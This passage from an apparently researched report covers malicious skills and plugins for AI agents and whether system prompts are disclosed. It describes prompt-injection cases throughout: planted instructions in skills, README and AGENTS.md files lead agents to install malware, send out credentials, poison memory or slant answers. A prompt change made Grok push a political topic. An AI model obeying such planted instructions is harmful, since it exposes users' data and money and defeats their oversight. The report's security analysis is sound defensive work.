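The study was also designed to find theft and sabotage, so it would have missed slanted advice. A skill passed from the second stage to the third if it sent out the fake credentials, made unexplained connections, unpacked disguised code or tried to gain extra permissions. An instruction to recommend Brightwell kettles would cause none of these. The 0.16% figure therefore doesn't measure how many skills favour a product or treat groups of people differently.

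### OpenClaw and its marketplace

OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own computers, where it can execute commands, change files and use the network. Users mostly get its skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace that was not among the registries Liu and colleagues studied.

On 2 February 2026, VirusTotal reported that it had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills and found malicious characteristics in hundreds, though some of those it flagged were only badly written. One ClawHub user had published 314 skills, all of which VirusTotal judged malicious. They were presented as finance trackers, social media tools and other everyday helpers, and setting up any of them required the user to download and run an outside program. One, named after Yahoo Finance, led Mac users to software that steals passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

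No antivirus engine flagged that skill, because it contained almost no code. As VirusTotal put it, "The malware is the workflow." The company found the problem by having a language model read the whole skill and summarise what would happen if someone followed it.

Three days later, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) at the security company Snyk published *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a study of 3,984 skills from the major marketplaces. They confirmed 76 malicious payloads and found at least one critical security problem in 13.4% of the skills. At least eight skills they had manually confirmed as malicious were still on ClawHub when the report came out.

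OpenClaw responded by partnering with VirusTotal, according to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*. ClawHub kept growing, and *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) collected the latest public versions of 67,453 OpenClaw skills. Automated scanners sometimes gave conflicting results on these skills. In November, Pogorelec (2026) covered a new count by the security company Acronis in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. Some of those 575 may be the same skills VirusTotal described in February.

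### Why later counts are so far apart

The largest survey, by the security company ESET, covered 900,000 skills in public repositories (Palmer, 2026, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). Over the first half of 2026, the number ESET considered suspicious grew from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious grew from about 600 to over 3,000.

The fivefold rise may mean the danger is growing, but the number of skills was also growing quickly. Without the total at the start of the period, nobody can tell whether the malicious share went up. Some entries on such a list may also be experiments. ESET's *Security in AI agent platforms* describes a group of "debugging helper" skills that opened connections only within the local network, as a laboratory test would, but then went on to install cryptocurrency miners and steal login keys. ESET warns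 that a skill can look harmless at first and cause damage several steps later, which is a further reason to doubt that a 60-second test catches everything.

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (October 2026) reports the highest figure, 6,637 malicious skills out of 35,878 submitted to the company.

| Count | What it examined | Judged malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
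| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 skills in two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| VirusTotal, February 2026 | About 3,000 OpenClaw skills | At least 314 | At least 10% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 skills from major marketplaces | 76 payloads | About 1.9% |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | 900,000 skills in public repositories | Over 3,000 | About 0.3% |
| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 skills that people or programs submitted | 6,637 | 18.5% |

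People are more likely to send VirusTotal a file that worries them, so the 18.5% figure for submissions doesn't measure the chance that a skill from a registry is malicious. ESET's 0.3% and the 0.16% from Liu and colleagues are better estimates of that chance because both teams started from what the repositories and registries contained. The two figures are also reasonably close, given that the teams used different methods some months apart. The rate on ClawHub in early February was probably much higher than either, mainly because of one user.

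In its October figures, VirusTotal found no malicious code in 62% of the malicious skills, because the harmful part was an instruction in ordinary language. Only 90 of the 6,637 skills, or 1.4%, hid the instruction from someone reading the files, although VirusTotal calls that a minimum. In most cases, a person who read the files could have found the instruction, but might not have recognised it as harmful because the publisher may have worded it to look routine.

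Some of these instructions had aims other than theft. One skill that looked up World Health Organization statistics contained an instruction to report Nigeria's malaria figure as zero, whatever the data showed. Other skills tried to add entries to the agent's memory or standing instructions, where they could keep affecting its work after the user had deleted the skill. VirusTotal gave no count of these skills because legitimate ones also use memory, and simple rules could not reliably tell the two apart.

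### Downloads are not victims

Security companies often describe the danger in terms of install counts. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, from August 2026, reports research by Zenity Labs on attackers who copied existing skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

The 1.7 million downloads show that copied skills can spread widely, but they don't measure the number of victims. One person or automated system can download the same skill many times, and some downloads may have happened before the harmful code was added. Some installed copies may also never have been used, because agents open a skill's full instructions only when a request seems to call for them.

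The security firm AIR built a harmless skill as a test and says it reached 26,000 agents (Constantin, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, 2026). PC Gamer's *Welcome to the internet in 2026* (2026) reports thousands of malicious code repositories posing as skills or MCP servers, but does not indicate how many people they deceived.

There is much less evidence of actual harm. Liu and colleagues watched skills misbehave on test machines, which proves that the attacks work but involved no victims. VirusTotal identified the stealing software that some skills lead to, but did not report who lost what. None of these counts includes people who lost passwords or money. This is little reassurance, because someone whose password leaks may find out months later, if at all, and is unlikely to trace the loss to an invoice skill. Without a count of victims, nobody can yet estimate the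 damage from the numbers of skills or downloads.

### An instruction file that nobody installed

An agent can also pick up instructions that its user never chose to install. Programming agents such as OpenAI's Codex look in whatever folder they start in for a project's standard instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md, and follow it. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), since September Claude Code has also read AGENTS.md files if its own kind of instruction file is missing.

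In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an incident involving such a file in a customer's Downloads folder. A programming agent started in that folder read the file and tried to install a package that security researchers already knew to be malicious. Forever's monitoring software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran.

VPNLab's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines and presented the installation as preparation for the user's task. When Forever repeated the attack on its own machines, Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, and it also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

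Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Forever showed in an experiment that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without the visitor's approval, and the firm states in its headline that attackers are doing this. That is a plausible explanation, but the file could also have arrived with something the customer downloaded on purpose. The case is therefore good evidence that an agent obeyed a planted file, but not of who planted it or how.

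Forever found agents running in the Downloads folders of about half its customers, with more than 1,300 sessions of Claude Code alone. KIberblick notes that the firm sells monitoring for AI agents, which makes the report partly an advertisement. Its customers may also use agents more than most companies do. Still, this is a rare account of such an attack on a working computer. The attack got as far as an attempted installation, and nothing was stolen.

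Other files in a project can have a similar effect. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes an experiment with README files, which explain how to set up software. Instructions planted in these files led agents to send private data to an outside server in up to 85% of cases. That was the highest rate in the tests, so the average may be much lower. Google Cloud also warns that a project's files, settings and extension packages can affect what an agent trusts and runs.

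Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to fix here, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too generous, since an agent could ask before following an unfamiliar instruction file, or ignore such files in a folder that receives downloads. Omar could protect himself from this particular attack by starting his agent in a folder that holds only his invoices. But an installed skill could still open his other files, because its scripts would run with all his permissions. To limit that access, VirusTotal recommends running the agent in an isolated environment, away from passwords and personal data. The invoice skill could then open the invoices and little else.

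## What marketplace review and scanning catch

In June 2026 the security firm AIR described a skill it had built to test marketplaces and their scanners. The skill offered to design web pages, and every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe. AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents. Once people had installed it, AIR changed the instructions the agents followed without changing the skill itself.

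### Clean files, changeable instructions

According to The Hacker News (2026), the skill contained no setup instructions and instead sent the agent to a web page that AIR controlled. The page was harmless at first, but AIR later rewrote it. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the registry skills.sh, examined only the files in the package, so they found nothing to flag. The new instructions made the agent email the user's address to AIR so the firm could count the agents it had reached. A criminal could have used the same access to open files or send data out.

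The skill also looked popular. The maintainers of a well-known collection accepted it after a few days, and it then appeared under the collection's 36,000 GitHub stars (similar to likes), which people had given before the skill was added.

Nobody has independently confirmed AIR's figure of 26,000, or its statements that some of the agents belonged to corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of them all. AIR was launching a marketplace of vetted skills at the time. In September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* overstated the result, saying the experiment had "seized control of over 26,000 agents" when the script had only sent an email address. The same post reports that 925 skills were hijacked through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents, but these figures are also unconfirmed.

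The evidence for the weakness itself is stronger. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security firm Trail of Bits got past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners built into skills.sh. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that a skill is risky if it loads outside web pages, because the pages can change after someone has vetted the skill.

Approval therefore covers one version at one moment. If Omar installs an invoice skill that a scanner checked in March, the result may have been accurate then, but he can learn little from it about what the skill does in June if the publisher can change the files or a page they refer to.

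### Clones that changed later

Criminals have used the same delay. According to TechRadar, the copied skills that Zenity Labs reported in August 2026 were on skills.sh, owned by the cloud company Vercel, and had names similar to the originals. They did nothing harmful until they had built up downloads, and then the attackers added instructions to collect login keys, cloud passwords and database credentials and send them out. Zenity also found hundreds of packages whose names someone seemed to be reserving for later attacks, and because these were empty, a scanner would have found nothing harmful in them.

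Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified. Anyone who had already installed one still has to delete it by hand.

A marketplace could catch such changes by checking every update, but at least one did not. FAUN.dev's *Skill Issues* summarises Orca Security's research on a marketplace that scanned a skill when its publisher created it and again when it reached certain levels of popularity. Users could update all their skills at once, with no review of each update and no way to stay on a particular version. AppSec Adventures' *Skill Issues* (2026) adds that these updates came without a list of changes. Orca's researchers built three test attacks that passed the marketplace's audits, and one of the attacks became harmful only through an update.

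### Pinned versions that nobody verified

The usual protection against a harmful update is to *pin* a plugin to the version that someone reviewed. The marketplace records a 40-character code that identifies one exact snapshot of the plugin's files, and the agent should install only that snapshot.

On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had successfully installed the approved version. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could turn malicious without any action by the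 user.

AIR had reported the flaw to the companies in June. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 of Claude Code and OpenAI in version 0.146.0 of Codex, according to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026). As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google said it would not fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The fix is small. After downloading the plugin, the agent compares it with the pin and stops if they differ.

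AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve this problem, because the comparison has to happen inside the agent. That seems right, and it means users are safe only once they update the agent. AIR's claim that the flaw left "millions of agents vulnerable" is less informative, because an attacker first needed control of a plugin those agents used. Trent mentions test exploits that AIR built in May, but no real attack.

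### Twelve scanner settings, one test

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026; not the DarkMind team) reports the most thorough comparison of skill scanners. The team started with 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found by following up public reports and then looking for other skills from the same accounts. Of these, 607 (86.3%) used a fake prerequisite, meaning the skill looks ordinary but tells the user or the agent to first install another program, which does the harm. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703.

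A test on such a narrow sample would mostly measure how well scanners recognise one trick. The researchers therefore had a language model write more malicious skills, covering 15 kinds of harm, and tested each one by running it in an isolated environment. They kept the 3,214 that passed and added 27 from the scanners' own test files. The check was stricter for attacks in code. Attacks in written instructions also passed if the agent recognised and refused them, so some would not have fooled that agent.

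The 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub served as the harmless set. The table gives the share of malicious skills each scanner caught (its recall) and the share of harmless skills it wrongly flagged.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
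| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| SkillScan-Security | 84.0% | 63.6% |
| LLM Guard | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, rules only | 28.7% | 13.7% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| Panguard Skill Auditor | 18.6% | 5.7% |
| SkillScan | 14.5% | 6.1% |
| Skill Security Scan | 8.7% | 21.5% |

The scanner in the last row flagged harmless skills more often than malicious ones. The three best performers all use a language model to read the instructions together with the scripts, which lets them assess a skill's purpose. But they raise many false alarms, because harmless skills also install helper programs and ask for access keys. Scanners that look for known signs of malware raise fewer false alarms but miss most attacks.

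Sentry's full scanner caught 97.6% of attacks made through instructions, so the paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that the strongest scanner "collapses" on them. Sentry's main weakness was that it flagged 937 harmless skills. The other scanners did catch a smaller share of attacks in instructions than in code. AI-Infra-Guard, for example, caught 99.2% of attacks in code and 74.8% of attacks in instructions.

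VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 real skills, compared with 21.6% of the full set, because it recognises the programs behind the fake prerequisites. But it caught only three of the 33 real skills whose main purpose was to steal credentials. Guo and colleagues conclude that testing on known attacks alone is misleading, and they are right when the aim is to choose a scanner. However, the full set is also biased, because a model wrote most of its attacks to fill every category evenly, while real attackers have mostly repeated what works.

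VirusTotal's very low false-alarm rate also calls for some caution. The 4,000 harmless skills had already passed ClawHub's screening, and OpenClaw had made VirusTotal a partner in that screening. If VirusTotal's verdicts helped decide which skills stayed on ClawHub, it would flag few of those that remained. The researchers also did not check all 4,000 by hand, so a few of the "false" alarms may be correct.

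### Following the model's attention

Having a large model read every skill in full is expensive for a marketplace with a million skills. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) presents a cheaper method based on attention, the measurable weight a language model gives to each earlier word as it processes a text. The premise is that a planted instruction can't work unless the model gives it considerable weight.

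The software first splits a skill into passages, such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A very small model then processes the whole skill, and the software ranks the passages by the total attention their words receive. Only the top five go to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which judges whether each contains a malicious instruction.

In the laboratory, at a cautious setting, the method caught 11 of 21 malicious skills (52%) and wrongly flagged none of the 120 harmless ones. The same large model caught 10 when it judged every passage. The selection step therefore didn't reduce the number caught, but a difference of one skill is too small to show that it improved detection.

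The researchers then scanned 134,934 skills from the marketplaces LobeHub, skills.sh and ClawHub for about $34. Having the large model read each skill in full would have cost about $76. Two of the researchers reviewed 359 skills that one or both of these methods had flagged:

| Reviewers' verdict | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Security-testing tools, offensive by design | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
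| Still disputed after review | 121 |

Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, or 131 malicious skills out of the 158 in the first and third rows, which excludes the disputed skills and the security tools. Confirmed malicious skills make up 36% of everything reviewed. A marketplace that had to act on each flag would also have to handle the disputed third, which two people with security training could not agree on.

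The attention method found 109 of the 131 malicious skills, including 68 of the 82 that were disguised as ordinary tools. Reading each skill in full found only 37 of those 82, perhaps because a single bad instruction is easy to overlook among pages of documentation. But it caught 22 malicious skills that the attention method missed, so the two methods work better together.

The paper also reports that its method caught 62 of 65 malicious skills, while a scanner called SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. The comparison favours the new method because the skills came from the reviewed flags, and that method had raised most of those flags. The new method also flagged 7 of the 13 harmless skills in the test, while SkillSpector flagged one and Cisco's scanner flagged none.

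### A rare problem produces many false alarms

Even a good scanner gives mostly wrong warnings when few skills are malicious. The registry study confirmed 0.16% of skills as malicious, which would be 160 in a marketplace of 100,000. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

- It catches 0.90 × 160 = 144 malicious skills and misses 16.
- It also flags 0.05 × 99,840 = 4,992 harmless skills.
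- Altogether it flags about 5,140 skills, of which 144 (2.8%) are malicious.

In general, if *p* is the share of skills that are malicious, *r* the scanner's recall and *f* its rate of false alarms, the share of flagged skills that are malicious is:

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At five minutes per flag, reviewing all 5,140 would take about 430 hours, or nearly eleven working weeks. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.14% for half the flags to be correct. The next table shows the same calculation for some of the results from *MalSkillBench*.

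| Scanner | Skills flagged out of 100,000 | Malicious skills among them | Malicious skills missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 23,540 | 157 | 3 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 15,610 | 139 | 21 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 2,090 | 46 | 114 |
| VirusTotal | 130 | 35 | 125 |

A marketplace that blocked everything Sentry's scanner flagged would lose nearly a quarter of its legitimate skills. One that relied on VirusTotal would block few legitimate ones but miss most attacks. If the attacks resembled those already known from ClawHub, however, VirusTotal would catch about 141 of the 160.

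One remedy is to run a second check on the skills the first one flags. If the second had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 380 skills would remain, and a third of them would be malicious. In practice, scanners tend to misclassify the same skills. When Guo and colleagues required Sentry's scanner and two older kinds of security tool to agree, false alarms fell below 2%, but recall fell to about 36%. Running the flagged skills on a test machine, as the registry study did, provides a second check based on different evidence.

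Agents don't reliably stop attacks that a scanner misses. In *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain*, Vaughan (2026) cites a test of 2,826 malicious skill files in which the attacks succeeded about 96% of the time on Gemini CLI and at least 71% of the time on Qwen Code, another coding agent.

### Who checks, and whether they check again

OpenAI has the most explicit rules on updates. A changed skill in its public plugin directory needs new scans and a new review, but a connected server can change after automated checks alone (see the section on its GPT Store). That leaves room for the kind of change AIR made, in which the approved files stay the same but something they connect to changes.

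Anthropic's Claude Code, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI can all install plugins from marketplaces. AIR describes a system in which a marketplace or a company reviews a plugin once and pins the approved version. But Red Hat (2026), a software company, warned in August that Claude Code's plugin updates had no pinning or other verification, so anyone who reinstalled a plugin got the publisher's latest version. The two accounts are compatible if pinning is optional for the marketplace. A user would then need to know whether a marketplace pins its plugins, as well as which agent it serves.

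KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming* reports that, since November 2026, a company's administrators can restrict Microsoft's Copilot to skills, tools and extensions that arrive through plugins. They can also send Microsoft's monitoring service a record of what agents do. The restriction stops employees from adding skills from just anywhere, but someone at the company still has to decide which plugins to trust. Google is moving people from Gemini CLI to another product, Antigravity, and those who stay on Gemini CLI won't get the pinning fix.

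ClawHub publishes security reviews of individual skills, with a severity and confidence level for each finding. In one review, ClawHub noted that a skill asked for an access key, judged this normal for the skill's purpose and advised using a key with few privileges. It was more concerned about wording that presented information as already verified by other agents, which could put false facts into the agent's memory. This review is more useful to Omar than a green tick because it explains what the skill can reach. But it covers the files only as they were at the time, so it protects him from later changes only if ClawHub repeats it.

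These differences may matter more as plugins become portable. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, Vercel and the maker of Cursor published Agent Plugins 1.0, a common format for packaging skills and tool connections. The format lets publishers prepare one package for several products, but unless marketplaces share what they reject, a dishonest publisher could submit the same package to every marketplace and wait for the least careful one to accept it.

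### What fixed versions, signatures and limits can do

Pinning to one version, if the agent verifies it, would have protected people who installed one of Zenity's clones while it was still harmless. It would not have stopped AIR's test, where the files never changed, or a skill that was malicious from the start. Pinning also blocks fixes to legitimate software, so someone has to review and approve new versions periodically. Trent recommends verifying pinned plugins and turning off automatic updates wherever that verification is incomplete.

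A publisher's digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has altered it since. This would make it harder to pass off a copied skill as the original, if the agent shows the publisher's verified name and the user knows which name to expect. It could also expose someone who takes over a repository, unless they also get the signing key. Signatures would help with removals too. Two accounts published 81% of the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' ClawHub sample, so a marketplace that could tie each account to a real person or company could block most of those skills at once. But a signature doesn't show that a skill is safe, because a dishonest publisher can sign a malicious one just as easily.

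VirusTotal recommends running agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from attacks that review misses. According to Red Hat, Claude Code plugins don't run in one. A skill that needs the internet is harder to contain because it can send out whatever the sandbox lets it read.

The way plugins are built also weakens limited permissions. A skill can start a command, which runs a script, which contacts an outside server. Red Hat points out that the user agreed only to the installation, not to the steps that follow. Asking Omar to approve each step would give him a real choice, but there would probably be too many requests to consider properly. It would be more practical for him to set permissions by type of access when he installs the skill, for instance letting it read his invoices but not contact an address he hasn't approved.

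### Slanted advice passes the same checks

Suppose the publisher of Review Sorter turns it into a skill, keeps the rule favouring Brightwell kettles, and submits it to a marketplace. The skill has no script, opens no private files and makes no outside connections. The publisher's signature is valid, and running the skill in a sandbox doesn't affect the rule.

Malware scanners are not designed to find such a rule. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* describes a commercial product that looks for malicious instructions, prompt injection, data theft and untrusted outside code. Etteib and colleagues sorted the 82 disguised attacks they found into six categories by purpose. Of these, 69 were thefts of credentials or malicious installers, and no category covered favouring a product.

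The closest category in *MalSkillBench* is "content manipulation", which means putting biased or false content into an agent's output. AI-Infra-Guard caught 35.8% of these skills, and Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 32.1%. Sentry's full scanner caught more than 91%, but it also raised all those false alarms. Nearly all the examples came from a model instructed to write attacks. Only one of the 703 real skills fell into this category. That is weak evidence that such skills are rare, because *MalSkillBench* started from public reports of malicious skills, and a user like Omar would have had nothing to report.

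A review sorter is supposed to contain sorting rules, so to flag the one about Brightwell, a scanner would have to judge whether a special rule for one brand serves the skill's advertised purpose. A marketplace could test this with the paired complaints suggested earlier for Omar, using every brand mentioned in the skill's instructions. It could also require publishers to declare which companies pay them, so that a reviewer knows which brands to try first.

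## Disclosing the instructions to users

A marketplace that makes publishers declare who pays them could show those declarations to users. Some researchers and governments go further and want the instructions themselves published. For this to help Maya, the published text would have to include what the firm behind Trip Helper wrote and match the text in use, and somebody would have to read it. The few AI companies that publish system prompts publish only their own, and neither American nor EU law gives users a general right to see a builder's instructions.

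### What users say they want

In their 2026 paper, Neumann and colleagues first collected 1,309 system prompts to see what they usually contain. Only 32 came from official channels, mainly Microsoft's templates and Anthropic's published prompts. The rest came from popular collections on GitHub, and 1,107 of them were written for a single purpose, like the instructions of custom GPTs. Some of the collections include prompts that people extracted from closed products, so the wording may contain errors.

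The team read 41 prompts line by line, labelled each kind of instruction and grouped the labels into themes. A language model then proposed 240 themes across the whole collection, and the researchers sorted these into seven topics: the assistant's role, its abilities, its communication style, safety and legal compliance, technical operation, values, and the quality of answers. None of the seven is about promoting products, so the survey that followed did not include instructions such as "suggest Casa Norte hotels first" as a separate topic.

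The survey had 109 participants from 19 countries, more than half of them in Britain or the United States. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. All were fluent in English and had used a chatbot before, and 44% used AI at least once a day. Each person saw real examples from three of the seven topics.

| What participants wanted | Share |
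|---|---|
| Definitely some insight into system prompts | 67.9% |
| Insight in certain situations | 21.1% |
| No insight | 11.0% |
| Some influence over system prompts | 78.9% |
| Unrestricted editing | 8.3% |

When people picked particular topics to see, they most often chose safety and compliance (20.5%) and the quality of answers (20.2%), and least often technical operation (7.6%). The most popular form of disclosure was the full text (27% of choices), followed by a summary (23%). People mostly wanted the full text in the settings and a summary at the start of a chat. They would rather set preferences or choose between ready-made options than write the instructions themselves.

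Participants were least comfortable with instructions that give the assistant a role, though their average answer was still on the comfortable side. Their main worry about system prompts in general was a biased worldview. One participant feared that "companies may try to manipulate the AI" for their own benefit, which is similar to Maya's situation.

Agreeing with transparency in a survey takes no effort, and these respondents had just spent a good part of an hour thinking about system prompts. The result is good evidence that people dislike secrecy once someone explains it to them, but only weak evidence that they would open a settings page and read 2,000 words of instructions.

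### What companies publish

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in August 2024, starting with three models (Willison, 2024). xAI followed in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared companies in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) and found in July 2025 that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published no system prompts for their leading systems. Meta and DeepSeek let anyone download their models but did not disclose the prompts of the services they ran themselves. The November edition still found no published prompts from Google DeepMind or Meta.

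Even Anthropic publishes only part of the text. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* gives one version of the core prompt, used in some chats with web search turned off. Chats with web search use other versions, which the company does not publish. The institute's July edition also cites Willison's finding that a published prompt left out the descriptions of the model's tools. This omission is serious because such descriptions can greatly affect how an assistant behaves.

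None of this covers third-party assistants. When Anthropic announced its policy, Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes* reported that the policy did not cover the service through which other firms build on Claude. xAI's collection includes text xAI adds to outside developers' requests, but not what those developers write. If Trip Helper ran on either company's model, Maya could read everything the company had published and find no mention of Casa Norte. OpenAI shows a custom GPT's instructions only to the person who built it.

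Anyone can already read the skills in public registries. Yet few of the malicious skills that VirusTotal found hid their instructions, so their publishers evidently did not expect many people to read them.

### How Grok's prompt became public

xAI started publishing after an embarrassment. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to people on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. In a statement that VentureBeat quoted at length, xAI called this an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The person responsible had got around the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had given the same explanation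 for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised stricter checks on employees' edits and a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. But it never released the altered prompt that had caused the trouble, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out.

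The new policy had its first real test in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages. Outsiders could follow the repairs almost as they happened. Willison (2025) quoted a new line that told Grok not to take its opinions from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of itself. However, xAI's own account of what had gone wrong cited an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and Willison could not find that text anywhere in the history of the published prompts. He noted that xAI updated the collection by hand, and urged it to publish each new prompt automatically. (Neumann and colleagues connect the explanation about unauthorised changes with the July posts, but xAI's statement concerned May.)

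So publication gave outsiders a useful record of the repairs, but the line they most needed to see was missing from it.

### What the law requires

The most specific American rule on system prompts applies only to federal purchases. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it on 11 December 2025 to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (OMB, 2025) requires agencies to make truthfulness and ideological neutrality conditions of their contracts for language models. Agencies must also ask every vendor for a usage policy, a written summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs.

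System prompts are not on that compulsory list. An agency may ask about them if it decides it needs more information, and it may ask a reseller what system prompts or filters the reseller has added to another company's model. The disclosure goes to the agency, not to the public. Neumann and colleagues write that some jurisdictions require vendors to disclose system prompts, but the American memorandum makes this optional.

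One clause still gives vendors a reason to show users their instructions. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". A vendor could apparently keep a slanted instruction by displaying it. The clause covers only ideology, so it would not apply to an instruction to favour a hotel chain.

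Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures, and the Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter on the subject in May. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Lawfare criticised OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts "a free pass". The second criticism is slightly overstated, because OMB tells agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest.

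Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving existing systems more time to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it, but it did not propose delaying the notice to users. Trip Helper can comply by telling users that it is an AI. Maya already knew that, as did nearly everyone in the British experiment where such a label made no difference. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, but recommending a second-best hotel would rarely meet that standard.

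The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to what Maya needs. Since 17 February 2024 it has required online platforms to label each advertisement and to say on whose behalf it appears, who paid for it and why this user is seeing it. But the Act defines a platform as a service that stores its users' information and distributes it to the public, and an advertisement as something the platform shows in return for payment. A service whose model writes advice for one traveller may not count as a platform, and the advice would probably not count as an advertisement if the firm behind Trip Helper owned the hotels and paid nobody to promote them.

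Ordinary consumer law fits better because it does not depend on the technology. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a business misleads consumers if it hides the commercial purpose of a practice in a way that is likely to affect their decisions. Since May 2022, the directive has also banned showing search results without disclosing paid placement. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, and under the commission's guidance, endorsers should disclose connections with a seller that their audience would not expect. Presenting an assistant as a neutral adviser while it promotes a paying hotel chain would probably break both sets of rules, but a regulator would have as much difficulty finding out as Maya would.

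### Who answers for a third party's text

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is generally whoever puts it on the market under their own name. The small firm behind Trip Helper would therefore have to give the notice, even though a larger company supplies the model. Under consumer law, the firm would also be responsible for the concealed promotion, and Casa Norte might be too if it paid for the promotion.

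A registry or store has a lighter burden. The Digital Services Act generally protects a company that stores other people's material until the company learns that something is illegal, and then it must act quickly. The company has no general duty to search for illegal material. A registry that ignores researchers' evidence of a malicious skill is therefore in a much weaker legal position than one that never received such evidence.

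Responsibility is harder to assign when a template has been copied. The college that wrote a career-advice prompt for 20-year-olds never dealt with Ruth, the 58-year-old bookkeeper. The job centre used the prompt with her and could have read and tested it, so it should answer for the result. Its job would be easier if the prompt came with a history. Neumann and colleagues propose that organisations record who wrote each instruction, when and why, and who approved it. A note such as "for our undergraduates" would probably have led someone to delete the line.

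### The case against publishing everything

Builders argue that their instructions are trade secrets. Keeping them secret offers little protection, since researchers have easily got custom GPTs to reveal their instructions. But extracting instructions still takes some effort and the extracted text may contain mistakes, whereas publishing them would give every competitor an exact copy.

Security is a stronger objection, because someone who knows the exact wording of a safeguard can look for what it fails to cover. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 73% of participants accepted this as a valid argument and 57% accepted that publication could help people misuse the system, though 89% still wanted at least some disclosure. A company could publish everything except its safety rules. But a dishonest company could then hide an awkward instruction among those rules, so someone independent would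 have to check what the company withheld.

Few users will read prompts as long as the nine Anthropic ones in the collection, which averaged 11,714 characters, or roughly 2,000 words. They don't all need to, because others can read the prompts for them. Willison and other outsiders read Grok's prompts and reported what had changed. This works for a famous chatbot with enthusiasts and critics watching it, but nobody is likely to do the same for Trip Helper or for one of several hundred thousand custom GPTs.

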